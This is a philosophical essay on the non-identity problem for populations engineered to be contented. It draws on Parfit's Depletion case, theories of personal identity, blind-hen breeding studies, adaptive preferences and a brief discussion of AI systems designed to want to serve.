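# The non-identity problem for populations engineered to be contented

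## How the non-identity problem arises for people designed to be contented

The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about choices that determine who will exist. Some of these choices leave people badly off, but those people would never have existed if the choice had gone the other way. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say what was wrong with the choice, because it seems to have made nobody worse off. Philosophers have mostly studied the problem through examples from parenthood and environmental policy. It also arises, in a harder form, when someone designs a population from the start and chooses what its members will want.

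Suppose the founders of a remote settlement can create a million people using one of two designs. The first gives people the usual human range of wants. The second gives them a taste for plain food, a small room, a few companions and the same simple work every day, with no curiosity about the outside world and no wish for change. The founders choose the second design because such people cost less to keep. The settlers live to eighty. When visitors ask, the settlers sincerely reply that they are glad to be alive and lack nothing.

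Many people would feel that the founders did something wrong, or at least that a million people with ordinary wants would have been the better population to create. The settlers' satisfaction is engineered contentment, because a designer secured it by choosing what they would want, without improving their circumstances. It is also the result of original design, because the founders fixed these wants when they created the settlers. Later conditioning, which changes the wants of people who already exist, is much easier to condemn. If the founders had drugged a million ordinary adults out of their curiosity, each of those adults would have lost something she had and cared about, whereas the settlers never had that curiosity.

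### How easily any of us might not have existed

The British philosopher Derek Parfit, who named the problem, claimed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that if your parents had not conceived a child within a month of when they conceived you, you would never have existed. Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm cell out of millions. A delay of a few seconds would almost certainly have brought a different sperm cell to the egg, and a delay of a month would have changed the egg as well. Parfit chose a month because he thought that if only the sperm differed, the question "would that child have been me?" might have no answer. He made a claim only about what would in fact have happened, and left open what could have happened, so that people with rival theories of personal identity could all agree with him.

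Gregory Kavka called this feature of our lives the "precariousness" of existence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Nonidentity Problem*). In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), he credited Robert Adams, Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with independently discovering a surprising argument based on it, which concludes that present people have no obligation to promote the well-being of future generations, except perhaps the next few.

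Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, compared two women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die of a disease at forty unless she takes a painless treatment, which would let the child live to eighty. If Ruth refuses, she does her child a comparative harm, meaning that she makes someone worse off than that same person would otherwise have been. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the disease and die at forty, and if she waits two months, she will have a child who lives to eighty. Most people think Clare ought to wait. But the child she would have in two months would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different child. If she conceives now, her child gets forty years that are probably well worth living, and that child would otherwise never have existed.

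Saying that waiting would be better for "her child" obscures the problem. Before the choice, "her child" can mean whichever child Clare turns out to have, but once she has had a child, it means one particular person, and the decision was no worse for that person.

### Depletion

Parfit's best-known case, Depletion, raises the same difficulty for a whole society rather than one family. A community must decide whether to use up certain resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, the quality of life will be slightly higher than under conservation for the next three centuries, then much lower for many centuries, because people will have to find substitutes for what their ancestors consumed. (The corrected text of the chapter, Parfit's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), changes three centuries to two.) In the version called Greater Depletion, the later people live about as well as the present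 generation. In Lesser Depletion, they live much better than the present generation, but still far worse than they would have under conservation.

The choice between the two resource policies affects who lives in those later centuries, because it changes whom people meet and marry, and when they conceive. At first only a few children would owe their existence to the chosen policy, but the share would grow with each generation until nobody in the community would have been born under the other policy. Parfit asks his readers how many of them would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

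So the community depletes its resources, and centuries later millions of people live much worse than other people would have lived. People disagree about whether bringing someone into existence can benefit that person, but Parfit argues that on either view the choice is not worse for the people who live later. If being brought into existence cannot be a benefit, Depletion is still not worse for them, because having a life worth living is not worse than never existing. If it can be a benefit, Depletion benefits them by giving them lives worth living.

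Here, a life worth living is one that contains enough good, on balance, for the person who lives it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes people with such lives as not so miserable that never existing would have been better for them. A life can meet this low standard and still be short, poor or restricted.

The person-affecting principle turns this into a moral problem. It holds that an act can be wrong, or an outcome worse, only if it is worse for someone. Parfit's shorthand for it is "what is bad must be bad for someone". The principle is attractive, and much everyday moral complaint relies on it, since we usually explain a wrong by pointing to the person who suffered it. But nobody is worse off in Depletion, so the principle implies that the great fall in the quality of life provides no reason at all against the policy. Parfit found this very implausible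 and concluded that we must reject the principle. As evidence, he reports that most people who consider the case agree that the fall must count for something. Some philosophers accept the implication instead, and no experiment could settle the disagreement. Still, the case seriously challenges the principle, because hardly anyone starts out doubting that the later people are badly off compared with those who might have lived instead.

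### The argument applied to designed people

Put the settlers in the place of the depleted generations and the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Under any other design, these people would not have existed.
2. Their lives are worth living.
3. So creating them did not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. An act is wrong, or an outcome worse, only if it is worse for someone.
5. Creating them made nobody else worse off.
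6. So creating them was not wrong, and the outcome is not worse than the alternative.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a fault in one of the lines above it. Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, given the assumption that a life worth living is no worse for a person than never existing. A few philosophers would reach premise 3 without premise 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Heyd holds that comparing a person's existence with her non-existence makes no sense. If he is right, no act of creation can make the created person worse off, however miserable she is. Most people will find that hard to accept, and the argument is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on it.

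Premise 4 combines two principles that Parfit separates. One is that no outcome is worse unless it is worse for someone, and the other is that no act is wrong unless it is worse for someone. A person can accept one without the other. As Parfit reads him, David Boonin grants that a choice like Depletion makes things go much worse but denies that the choice is wrong. On this kind of view, we can regret that the settlement's founders did not create the people with ordinary wants and still hold that the founders did nothing wrong.

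The wording of premise 4 also matters, because "worse for someone" is narrower than "bad for someone". Non-comparative harm would mean putting a person in a state that is bad in itself, whatever her alternative was. If such harm is possible, an act could be bad for the settlers without being worse for them. Kavka's example of a couple who conceive a child under a contract to hand it over as a slave has led many readers to suspect that something like this must be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the principle allows for it by asking whether a choice makes things worse for, harms or is otherwise bad for someone. The six-line argument above has to use the narrower wording, because premise 3 shows only that the settlers are not worse off.

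The case stipulates premise 5: the founders save money, and the settlement is too remote to affect its neighbors. Real projects of this kind would seldom meet this condition, because a choice that determines who exists usually also affects some people who would have existed anyway, and those people have ordinary grounds for complaint.

### Why contentment makes the problem harder

In both the settlement and Depletion, the population would not otherwise have existed, its members have lives worth living, and it strongly seems that other people could have had better lives. The cases differ in how we know that the population is badly placed.

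The philosopher David Velleman thinks that much of the non-identity problem would remain even if the same people were born whatever we did. In *Persons in Prospect*, he imagines the people of a depleted twenty-second century walking to work and reading by candlelight, and having to acknowledge that we could not have saved the resources for them. These people can say what they lack. They may be glad that their ancestors were wasteful, since they would not otherwise exist, and still wish they had trains. They would agree with an outsider who said that their lives were hard.

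The settlers will not agree that they are badly off, and telling them more about their history will not change their minds, because they want the small rooms they have. That claim must therefore be justified without their agreement, and whether it can be depends on what makes a life go well.

Subjectivism about well-being is the view that how well a person's life goes depends on her own attitudes, such as her desires or her satisfaction. On a simple version of this view, the settlers' lives go very well, and quite possibly better than those of people with ordinary wants, most of whom die with some of those wants unmet. An objective theory of well-being holds that some things, such as autonomy or knowledge, make a life better whether or not the person wants them. On such a theory, the settlers' lives lack much of what makes a life good. We can mostly ignore this dispute in Depletion. Parfit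 notes that "worse off" could refer to a person's happiness, her standard of living or the broader quality of her life, and he settles on the last without much argument. The choice matters little there, because a depleted society presumably does worse on all three. It matters more for the settlers, who have a low standard of living and a high level of happiness, and whose quality of life is open to dispute.

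This weakens Parfit's argument against the person-affecting principle, which relies on our being surer that a great fall in the quality of life matters than that everything bad must be bad for someone. A subjectivist can reply that the quality of life in the settlement has not fallen. She can then keep premise 4 and accept the conclusion without giving up much, since she thinks nothing of value is missing. Her opponent has to win an argument about well-being before using the settlement as a counterexample. Someone who already holds an objective theory is in a better position, since she can treat the settlement as a version of Depletion in which people lack knowledge and autonomy instead of resources. But no settler shares her view of what is missing. Her theory also does not refute premise 2 by itself, because premise 2 claims only that the settlers' lives are worth living, and lives that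 lack important goods can still be worth living.

Engineered contentment also closes off an objection that Parfit left partly open. The objection is that the later people in Greater Depletion have a right to opportunities as good as those of other generations, and that it is wrong to create people whose rights nobody can fulfil. Parfit doubted that this objection would work because of a letter to *The Times* from a man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born. After a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, the man wrote in protest that his early years had been hard but his life was now well worth living. Parfit thought that such a man could waive any right to a better start. The depleted generations might waive their rights too, but we cannot assume that all of them would, so Parfit allowed that an appeal to rights "may provide some objection".

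Even this remainder may be lost in the settlers' case. If the founders can give people a taste for small rooms, they can presumably also give them a lasting gladness at having been made that way, and then every settler will waive any complaint. It is far from obvious that such a waiver should count, since the people it excuses made the settlers ready to give it. But rejecting the waiver means claiming that a person's sincere acceptance of her own life can fail to settle whether someone wronged her in creating it, a claim nobody needs to make about the man who wrote to *The Times*.

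The argument is weaker in one respect for the settlement than for Depletion. Parfit's claim that the later people would not otherwise have existed depends on eggs, sperm and the timing of conception, which he called superficial facts about our reproductive system. Designed people may not come into existence that way. If the founders started with a stock of embryos and could have given the same embryos ordinary wants, it is much less clear that the settlers could not have existed with ordinary wants, so premise 1 needs its own defense.

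*Does a different design mean a different person?* covers that defense and the objections to it. *Does built-in contentment make a life good?* covers premise 2, that the settlers' lives are worth living. *What person-affecting views say about creating contented people* examines premise 4, the claim that nothing is wrong or worse unless it is worse for someone, in the versions its defenders hold. *Can people be wronged without being made worse off?* covers the part of premise 4 about acts, and considers whether an act could harm people or violate their rights even if premise 3 is true. *The dispute over creating people who want to serve* tests premises 2 and 4 together on the willing servant, a being created to serve others that wants to serve and has no contrary desire. *Comparing whole populations when no one is worse off* compares the part of premise 4 about outcomes with impersonal principles,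 which rank outcomes by how good the lives in them are, whoever lives them. *Judging a successor civilization designed by AI* covers the hardest case for premise 5, that nobody else loses, in which designed beings replace or outgrow present humanity. The conclusion weighs which premises still hold.

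## Does a different design mean a different person?

Premise 1 is that the settlers would not have existed under any other design. Parfit could rely on the matching claim about Depletion, but the settlement's founders could have produced a contented population in several ways. Premise 1 is true for some of these and doubtful or false for others.

Much depends on what makes someone the person she is. On the origin view, a person who grew from one egg and one sperm cell could not have grown from another pair. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who gave this view its best-known defense, applied it to objects too, arguing that a carpenter who had started with a different block of wood would have made a different table. On the psychological view, a person's identity lies in her memories, character and wants. Philosophers developed this view mainly to explain how someone stays the same person over time,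 whereas Premise 1 concerns whether the person in one possible history is the same as the person in another. The simplest way to extend the psychological view to that question is to hold that a being with a radically different mind would have been someone else.

### Four ways to produce contentment

The founders might choose between embryos by fertilizing many eggs, looking for genes that lead to a placid and incurious temperament (supposing there are such genes), and implanting only the embryos that carry them. If they had wanted curious people, they would have implanted other embryos. So on either view of identity, none of these settlers would have existed under the other design. Clare's choice about when to conceive also determined who would exist. The British Parliament evidently thought such choices could still matter, because since 2008 the law has forbidden clinics to prefer an embryo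 with a known serious abnormality over one without.

The founders might instead edit embryos. They start with a million embryos that would grow into people with ordinary wants and change some genes in each before implanting it. Every settler then grows from the same egg and sperm she would have grown from without the editing. A shared origin doesn't guarantee that she is the same person, since identical twins share one. But each embryo here will become only one child, and it is natural to say that the founders did something to that child. Some people who favor gene editing over embryo selection argue similarly that removing a disease benefits a particular future child, whereas selection only replaces one child with another. If that is right, removing a child's curiosity can presumably harm her, provided that curiosity would have been good for her, and Premise 1 is false.

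The psychological view makes it easier for the founders to argue that editing an embryo changes who exists. An embryo has no memories or wants, so the curious adult and the placid adult who might grow from it would not share any stretch of mental life. We could conclude that they are different people, so editing changes who exists just as selection does. This is not absurd for a drastic edit, but a large mental difference isn't enough to make them different people. An infant who suffers brain damage in a fall may grow up with a mind quite unlike the one she would have had, yet the fall clearly happened to her. A defender of the founders can answer that the infant already had a mind, however slight, and the embryo did not. In that case, an edit in the first weeks of pregnancy would create a new person, while a drug with the same effect in the eighth month would injure an existing one.

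The founders might also reply that curious people are expensive, and that they would have discarded any embryo they could not edit. So no settler is worse off than she would in fact have been without the editing. With this reply, the founders give up premise 1, which is about other designs, and support premise 3 with a fact about their own intentions. Oddly, the more firmly they had resolved to create only contented people, the less those people could complain about. It seems at least as relevant that the founders could easily have left the same embryo unedited.

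Conditioning a child is the clearest case against premise 1. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales (2024) recalls the Deltas of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, a caste that spends its life serving Alphas and Betas. Their keepers show Delta babies flowers and then give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up hating nature and won't waste time on it. The babies existed before the shocks, so on the origin view any one of them could have grown up liking flowers. The same ought to be true on the psychological view, because the adult who hates flowers and the adult who would have loved them both continue the mental life of the same baby. If turning out so differently made them different people, no upbringing could be good or bad for a child, since any other upbringing would have produced somebody else, and few people would accept that as an excuse for a cruel orphanage.

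On Parfit's own view, the Deltas have a weaker complaint than this suggests. He thought that psychological connection, which comes in degrees, matters rather than identity. A grown Delta has little connection with the baby in the nursery, so on his view what happened there may matter less to her than an equal change made to her at thirty would.

Huxley's rulers breed the Deltas selectively as well as conditioning them, so premise 1 may hold for the breeding and fail for the shocks. This distinction gives the Deltas only limited grounds for complaint. If someone had spared a Delta the shocks and changed nothing else, she would have longed for flowers while spending her life in a factory. Given her station, the conditioning may have made her better off, so her complaint has to be about the station too.

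Finally, the founders might build each mind from nothing, perhaps as software. The origin view is hard to apply here because it is unclear what corresponds to the block of wood. If it is the hardware, the same mind could have had any character, but if it is the original program, a slight change of wants might have produced a different mind. The psychological view gives a clearer answer, which depends on the size of the change. A mind with a taste for small rooms could surely have had a taste for larger ones, but a mind whose contentment affects all its thinking would have had little in common with a restless alternative.

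Williams (2013) proposes answering such questions with counterpart theory instead of strict identity. On this theory, nobody exists in more than one possible history. To say that a settler could have been curious is to say that another possible history contains her counterpart, a curious person who resembles her in the relevant respects. Williams distinguishes biological, environmental and decisional counterpart relations. We no longer need to find a hidden fact about which possible mind is which, but the answer now depends on the resemblance we choose. If a settler's counterpart is whoever the founders would otherwise have made to fill her place, every settler has a curious counterpart. If counterparts must have similar wants, none does. The founders and their critics will each favor the relation that suits them, and we need an ethical argument to choose between the relations, although premise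 1 was supposed to be a factual starting point for ethics.

### The blind hens

Poultry breeding has produced a real case that resembles the Delta's predicament. Laying hens in large flocks tear out one another's feathers and sometimes kill and eat one another. Blind hens seem to do much less of this. Gum, Otis and colleagues (1980), in *An Autosomal Recessive Blind Mutant in the Chicken*, traced one kind of blindness, in which the retina has no rods or cones, to a single recessive gene, rc. A bird has this blindness only if it inherits the gene from both parents.

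*The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali, 1983) compared blind and sighted hens at two densities (1,000 and 2,000 square centimeters per bird) and in two flock sizes, with two replications. Over two months the blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs, and each took 44.1 grams less feed from the trough per day. Weight gain did not differ significantly. The blind hens were less socially active and had better feather cover, and crowding affected their performance less. Ali also measured white blood cells, adrenal glands and the stress hormone corticosterone, and thought the results gave circumstantial evidence that the blind hens were under less stress.

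Ali and Kimberly Cheng published what appears to be the same experiment in 1985. According to the summary in *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014), the birds were 20 to 28 weeks old, and the physiological measures did not show that either group was more stressed. Blind birds also had poor fertility because the males had trouble mating.

Later work was less favorable to the blind birds. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, by Collins and colleagues (2011), compared 20 genetically blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. The blind chicks sat and preened more and pecked at their surroundings less. In a follow-up experiment, Sandøe and colleagues report, nearly 30% of the chicks from one blind line died in the first two weeks, against 4% of the sighted chicks. Blind birds in these studies also walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into furniture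 and each other. Sandøe and colleagues suggest that Ali and Cheng's blind hens looked well off partly because their sighted controls were pecking each other so badly. The studies also used different mutations. For the original rc line, a 2026 preprint, *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input*, gives data from eight groups of 45 birds. The blind ones came out of tonic immobility, a frozen state used to measure fear, significantly sooner than the sighted ones. That may mean they were less afraid, or only that a bird that can't see the experimenter has less to react to.

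On this evidence, blind hens are a poor model of engineered contentment. Sandøe and colleagues think a blind hen probably still needs the company of the flock but finds it harder to keep up with the others. Unlike the founders of the settlement, who removed the want itself, the breeders removed only an ability.

In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson asked what would be wrong with breeding blind hens if they did suffer less in industrial barns, a question that doesn't depend on how the hens actually fare. Philosophers call such breeding "disenhancement". Utilitarians seem bound to approve of it, and most rights theories offer no clear objection, yet most people find it repellent. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement*, a paper from the debate that followed, describes this as a conflict between our intuitions and our arguments. Thompson tentatively suggested that the fault might lie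 in the breeders' character. *The dispute over creating people who want to serve* discusses this objection, which also applies to other designers.

Clare Palmer, a philosopher who later worked with Sandøe on the hens, replied in 2011 that the puzzle was deeper than Thompson had realized. Thompson had written that the disenhanced animals were better off than they otherwise might be. Palmer pointed out that blind hen A could not have been sighted, because if the farmer had bred for sight, a different bird, sighted hen B, would have hatched instead. So breeding a hen to be blind neither benefits nor harms it. Even the word "disenhancement" is misleading, because nobody took anything away from the hen. Sandøe and colleagues contrast the hen with a neutered cat, which surgery has altered.

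On Palmer's argument, the breeders didn't harm the hens by breeding them to be blind, but they also can't say they did it for the hens' own good. Similarly, if premise 1 is true, the founders can't claim to have helped the settlers by sparing them the frustrations of ordinary people, because the settlers would not have existed without the design.

Palmer limited her claim to changes that breeders make before any particular animal exists. That limit matters for the rc line, in which a bird needs two copies of the gene to be blind. A technician who replaced one copy in a fertilized egg would get a sighted chick from the same egg and sperm. On the origin view, then, the blind hen could have been sighted, and farmers could harm or benefit her if they edited hens instead of breeding them. The same would be true of the settlers if the founders switched from selection to editing.

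### Whether the timing matters

Palmer saw an awkward implication of her conclusion. Suppose farmers fed laying hens a chemical that blinded their embryos. Those chicks would otherwise have been sighted, so the chemical would have harmed them, or benefited them if blindness makes life in the barn easier. Yet a chick blinded in the egg and a chick bred blind would live the same kind of life in the same barn, and most people would see no moral difference between the two practices.

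Parfit argued for this conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* by comparing two medical programs. One would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child, and treat it. The other would test women who plan to conceive and advise those with a temporary condition to wait two months, so that they would have a different child, without the disability. There is money for only one program, and each would have the same effect in the same number of cases. Canceling the pregnancy program would be worse for particular children, while canceling the other would be worse for nobody. Parfit thought the two programs equally worthwhile, and he gave the name No-Difference View to the general claim that it makes no moral difference whether the people who are badly off would otherwise have existed.

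If Parfit is right, it makes no moral difference whether the founders selected embryos or edited them, and premise 1 can't excuse them even when it is true. But the No-Difference View does not imply that either method is wrong. Someone who is sure that selection is harmless could conclude that editing is harmless too. Most of Parfit's readers conclude instead that both are wrong, because they already agree that the disability makes a life worse. There is no such agreement about contentment.

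The No-Difference View also applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. It compares cases whose outcomes are the same for the people who end up living them, and in Parfit's programs the fetuses had no plans to upset. Conditioning adults is different because it would destroy projects they already have. We can therefore accept the view about embryos and still think it worse to condition adults than to design people from the start. The shocked Delta babies fall somewhere in between, since they already like flowers but not much else.

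Some people still think that harming an actual child is worse than creating a child who is worse off than another child who could have been created instead. They can reject the No-Difference View, but they then need to explain how much worse the harm is, and a small difference would do little to excuse the founders.

### Worse for "the settlers", whoever they are

One can also reply to Palmer that, although no particular being is worse off, whoever fits a certain description might be. For example, "her child" can mean whichever child Clare turns out to have. Philosophers call a claim about a particular individual *de re* and a claim about whoever fits a description *de dicto*. Even if the settlers are not worse off *de re*, "the people who live in the settlement" might be worse off *de dicto* than whoever would otherwise have lived there.

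The philosopher Caspar Hare has argued that this kind of comparison sometimes matters morally. His example is Tess, a state safety officer who makes people wear seat belts, which makes injuries in road accidents less severe. But taking a few seconds to fasten a belt changes when a driver reaches each junction, so most of the people in last year's accidents would not have been in accidents without the rule. Tess made things worse for many of them, because they would otherwise have got home safely. She still did her job well, because her job was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be. Hare concludes that we should sometimes ask what would have happened to the person in your position, even if that person never exists. Parents might owe similar consideration to "our child", and the founders to "our settlers".

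David Boonin objects that Tess's job can be described in two ways. She might have to ensure that accident victims suffer less harm than other victims would have suffered, or that they end up healthier than other victims would have been. Under the second description, she could succeed by steering accidents toward very fit people, which is absurd. Under the first, her case has no bearing on creating people, because conceiving a blind child does not inflict an injury that some other child would have escaped. Boonin also describes a new doctor with more applicants than she can accept, who would have to turn the sick away if she had to do the best for "my patients", whoever they are.

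The doctor's case is uncomfortably close to the settlement. A doctor who admits only healthy people can truthfully report that her patients are doing well, and the founders can report the same of their settlers because they filled the role of settler with people who are easy to satisfy. If Hare's test requires the founders to make "our settlers" as well off as possible, and being well off means being satisfied, they have passed. So critics of the founders can use *de dicto* comparison to identify a victim only if they first show that contentment of this kind is a poor sort of life.

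This approach also requires a role for the settlers to occupy. A parent or a public official has a special responsibility for whoever ends up in their care, but it is less obvious what a company that manufactures contented workers owes to "our workers" before any exist. The comparison is also straightforward only if both designs fill the same number of places. If cheap, contented people let the founders create two million settlers instead of one million, it is unclear whom we should compare with whom.

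David Velleman also thinks about these cases *de dicto*, but for nearly the opposite reason. According to *Existence*, an article comparing the two philosophers, Velleman holds that we have no reason to care about the merely possible person one would otherwise have been, while Hare thinks that merely possible people have interests that count. Hare's version is more demanding for the settlement's founders, who would have to give weight to the curious people they never made.

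Hare reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to roles, using what he calls morphing. Imagine a row of possible embryos that runs from one that would become a settler to one that would become a curious person, each differing from the next by one tiny genetic change. Neighbors in the row would become the same person, unless even the slightest change in a person's origin would have made her someone else. Suppose also that each would be slightly better off than the one before. Someone who wants things to go well for the person each pair of neighbors would become will prefer each embryo to the one before it. If her preferences are consistent, she will also prefer the last embryo to the first, so her concern for individuals leads her to prefer that one person exist instead of another.

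A settler's friend could reject the step in the row at which the settler is replaced by someone else, because she is attached to this settler and doesn't want a slightly happier replacement. The founders don't have that reason, since they choose before there is anyone to be attached to. But the argument works only if each increase in curiosity makes life a little better. A subjectivist who notices that each increase also brings more unmet wants will rank the row in the opposite order and prefer the settlers.

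### Minds made by training

For artificial minds, Bales accepts something close to premise 1. He discusses advanced AI systems that matter morally and want only to serve people, and he supposes that they have wanted this since they came into existence. He argues that a system without servile desires would have "such a radically different psychology" that it would presumably be a different system. This is the psychological view, and it is strongest here because a being that wants only to serve would have very little in common psychologically with an independent one. Bales rejects the non-identity argument on other grounds, because he thinks that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off and that creating willing servants impairs their autonomy.

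In a footnote, though, he mentions that machine learning might involve something like brainwashing, if training changes desires that a system already has. He sets the possibility aside, but it could make premise 1 false. Developers usually start with a network whose numerical settings are more or less random and adjust them in many small steps, typically first so that the network learns to predict text and then so that it behaves as they want. If a future system acquired desires before the training that made it willing to serve, there would already be someone there to change, and that training would be conditioning. If it had no desires until that training, its willingness would be part of its original design.

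Copying complicates this further, because developers can save a network partway through training and train two copies of it toward different characters, one contented and one restless. Both copies continue the earlier network equally well, but because there are two, they can't both be identical with it. It doesn't clearly follow that the contented and restless copies would be different beings if the developers had made only one of them, a conclusion that would support premise 1. An embryo that might have split into twins is in much the same position, and we don't usually conclude that a different upbringing would have produced a different child. Also, if the saved network already had desires, it still has them, and training a copy would be more like making a second individual and brainwashing it than like brainwashing the first.

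A developer who wanted premise 1 to be true would therefore have a reason to instill contentment as early in training as possible, before the system had any other wants to lose. That might spare someone a real loss. But nobody yet knows how to tell when, if ever, a network begins to want anything, so the developer could not show that she had acted early enough.

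## Does built-in contentment make a life good?

Premise 2 is that the settlers' lives are worth living. The founders can support it by asking the settlers, all of whom sincerely reply that they are glad to be alive. We usually accept such evidence, but sometimes we discount it. If a woman who has spent thirty years in a miserable marriage tells us that she is content, we may suspect that she has merely stopped hoping for anything better. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell when this suspicion is justified, which work fairly well for the wife but are hard to apply to people who never hoped for anything better.

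### The fox and the grapes

An adaptive preference is one that someone has formed or changed to fit restricted options. The usual illustration is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. The social theorist Jon Elster made the fable famous among philosophers with *Sour Grapes* (1983), which asked why we should judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants when the arrangements may have shaped those wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, so we can hardly use his indifference to justify keeping him away from them, even though doing so frustrates none of his current wants.

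Not every adjustment of this sort is suspect. A Stoic who trains herself to want only what is within her power has thought about what she is doing, and the result may suit her very well. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, an online textbook chapter, explains that Elster was concerned with unconscious adaptation in reaction to the pain of wanting what one cannot have. The fox's mind relieves his frustration without his ever deciding to give up grapes, and it would have done so however good the grapes were.

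Nothing like this happened to a settler. She has always preferred small rooms and never wanted a large one, so she never suffered from lacking one, and her mind had no frustration to relieve.

A critic might answer that the founders adapted her preferences for her. They chose her wants to fit a small budget, so her preferences also reflect what was available rather than what was worth having. That is a fair description, but it is harder to turn into an objection than it was with the fox. We think the fox is missing something because he used to want the grapes. To make the same complaint about the settler, we need an account of what is worth having that doesn't depend on anything she has ever wanted, and a subjectivist doesn't believe there is one.

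Some philosophers who defend adaptive preferences would let the person's own judgment decide whether a preference is respectable. The fox's new preference is respectable if he reflects on how he lost his taste for grapes and is content to have lost it, but not if he would be embarrassed to learn what happened. The settlers easily meet this standard, since they know how they came to be and do not mind.

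### Judging someone's wants by her other wants

We can also ignore how a want arose and compare it with what the person wanted before, or would otherwise want. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is happily married and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace these attachments with a taste for things like mindless work and television, and he knows it would leave him more satisfied. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, discusses a variant in which the pill would turn him into a contented, obsessive reader of science. It concludes that taking the pill against his wishes would be worse for him, because it would be worse according to the attitudes he already has or would otherwise have had. If he refuses, the attitudes that favor the pill never exist, so he neglects nobody's wishes.

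*The Desire Machine*, a paper on well-being, points out that if we judge every change of wants by the wants that came before it, nearly every change is a mistake, including the changes involved in growing up. Adults who no longer try to become astronauts would have betrayed the children they once were. If we judge a change by the wants that follow it instead, we favor whichever wants are easiest to satisfy. Someone choosing between a desire to go to Mars and a desire to take up woodworking should then choose woodworking, and she would do better still to want whatever happens anyway. The paper imagines a machine that gives people this desire. After minor neurosurgery, its users approve of everything that occurs, stop trying to change anything and sink into lethargy.

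In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve uses numbers to show the same difficulty. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would acquire a banker's tastes and then succeed as a banker. Paul's limited preferences rank situations while his tastes stay fixed, and his extended preferences also rank the tastes he might have. On each set of extended preferences, the best combination of situation and tastes has a value of one, the worst has a value of zero, and gambles between these two determine the values of the rest. With his artist's preferences, Paul is indifferent between the life of a struggling artist and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best combination and a 20% chance of the worst, so that life has a value of 0.8. He values life as a successful banker with a banker's tastes at only 0.3. Once he has become a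 banker, he regards that life as the best possible and gives it a value of one.

If we measure each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. If we measure both lives by his present preferences, it lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. Voorhoeve rejects both results, because the first measure leaves out Paul's interest in deciding what sort of person to become and the second applies values he would no longer hold as a banker. Averaging the two sets of preferences by how long Paul holds each doesn't help either. If he spent thirty years with an artist's preferences and ten with a banker's, the average would imply that evening classes in art appreciation were good for him as a banker, even though he saw no value in them.

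Rosa Terlazzo, a philosopher who works on adaptive preferences, argues that we can accept both verdicts if we attach each to a time, so that the same preference can be good from a later standpoint and bad from an earlier one. Suppose an experience transforms someone and leaves her with an adaptive preference. Getting what she now prefers may be better for her, as she is now, than getting what she would have preferred without the experience. It may also be true that, before the experience, she would have been better off taking another path. This seems a sensible description of Paul and of the wife in the miserable marriage. We can wish her well in the life she now accepts and still regret, for the sake of the young woman she was, that she came to accept it.

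A settler has no earlier standpoint, because she never had other wants. If premise 1 is true, she has no alternative standpoint either, since the curious person the founders might have made would have been somebody else. Terlazzo's objection to an adaptive preference depends on a standpoint the settler lacks, so only the approving half of Terlazzo's verdict remains. Voorhoeve's second method starts from a person's preferences before a change, so it can't be applied to the settler, who didn't exist before the change. His first method gives her life a value of one if the founders made her prefer it to every alternative, whatever the life contains. Arneson had reason to refuse his pill because he would have lost Sam, his spouse, but the settler never had to give anybody up.

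These comparisons still have some force where premise 1 is false. The Delta babies already liked flowers when their keepers shocked them, whereas a settler who grew from an edited embryo had no earlier wants. She would have had different wants if the founders had left the embryo alone, and those would count under the forum post's reasoning. However, her actual wants support the opposite verdict, and it isn't obvious why wants that never existed should outweigh them.

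Heathwood, a subjectivist, thinks that they should not. In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (Heathwood 2020), he discusses an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a "complacency pill" that will gradually make you want them all. Heathwood judges each possible life by the wants you would have in that life, so he concludes that you would be better off accepting. The rival approach judges every possible life by the wants you actually have, so the new life would be worse for you if you declined it and better for you if you accepted it. Heathwood finds this bizarre. He admits that he wouldn't take the offer, and refusing doesn't seem irrational to him, but he leaves open what might make it rational. For a settler, the two approaches can't disagree if premise 1 is true, because she has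 the same wants in every life she could have had.

### The addict and the approving settler

A subjectivist may still hope to find a fault within the settler's own point of view. People often have wants that they wish they didn't have, and a life spent satisfying such wants might not be a good one. In an example from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning for the rest of your life, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects will be neither pleasant nor painful. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but Parfit will keep you supplied with the drug.

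Some theories of well-being, which Parfit calls Summative, assign a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, in proportion to its strength, and add them up. In Parfit's example, he injects you with an addictive drug, and you wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which you get. Your desire not to be an addict goes unfulfilled, but it is weaker than the morning desire, which is fulfilled thousands of times. Summative theories therefore imply that Parfit benefits you by injecting you, which he finds implausible.

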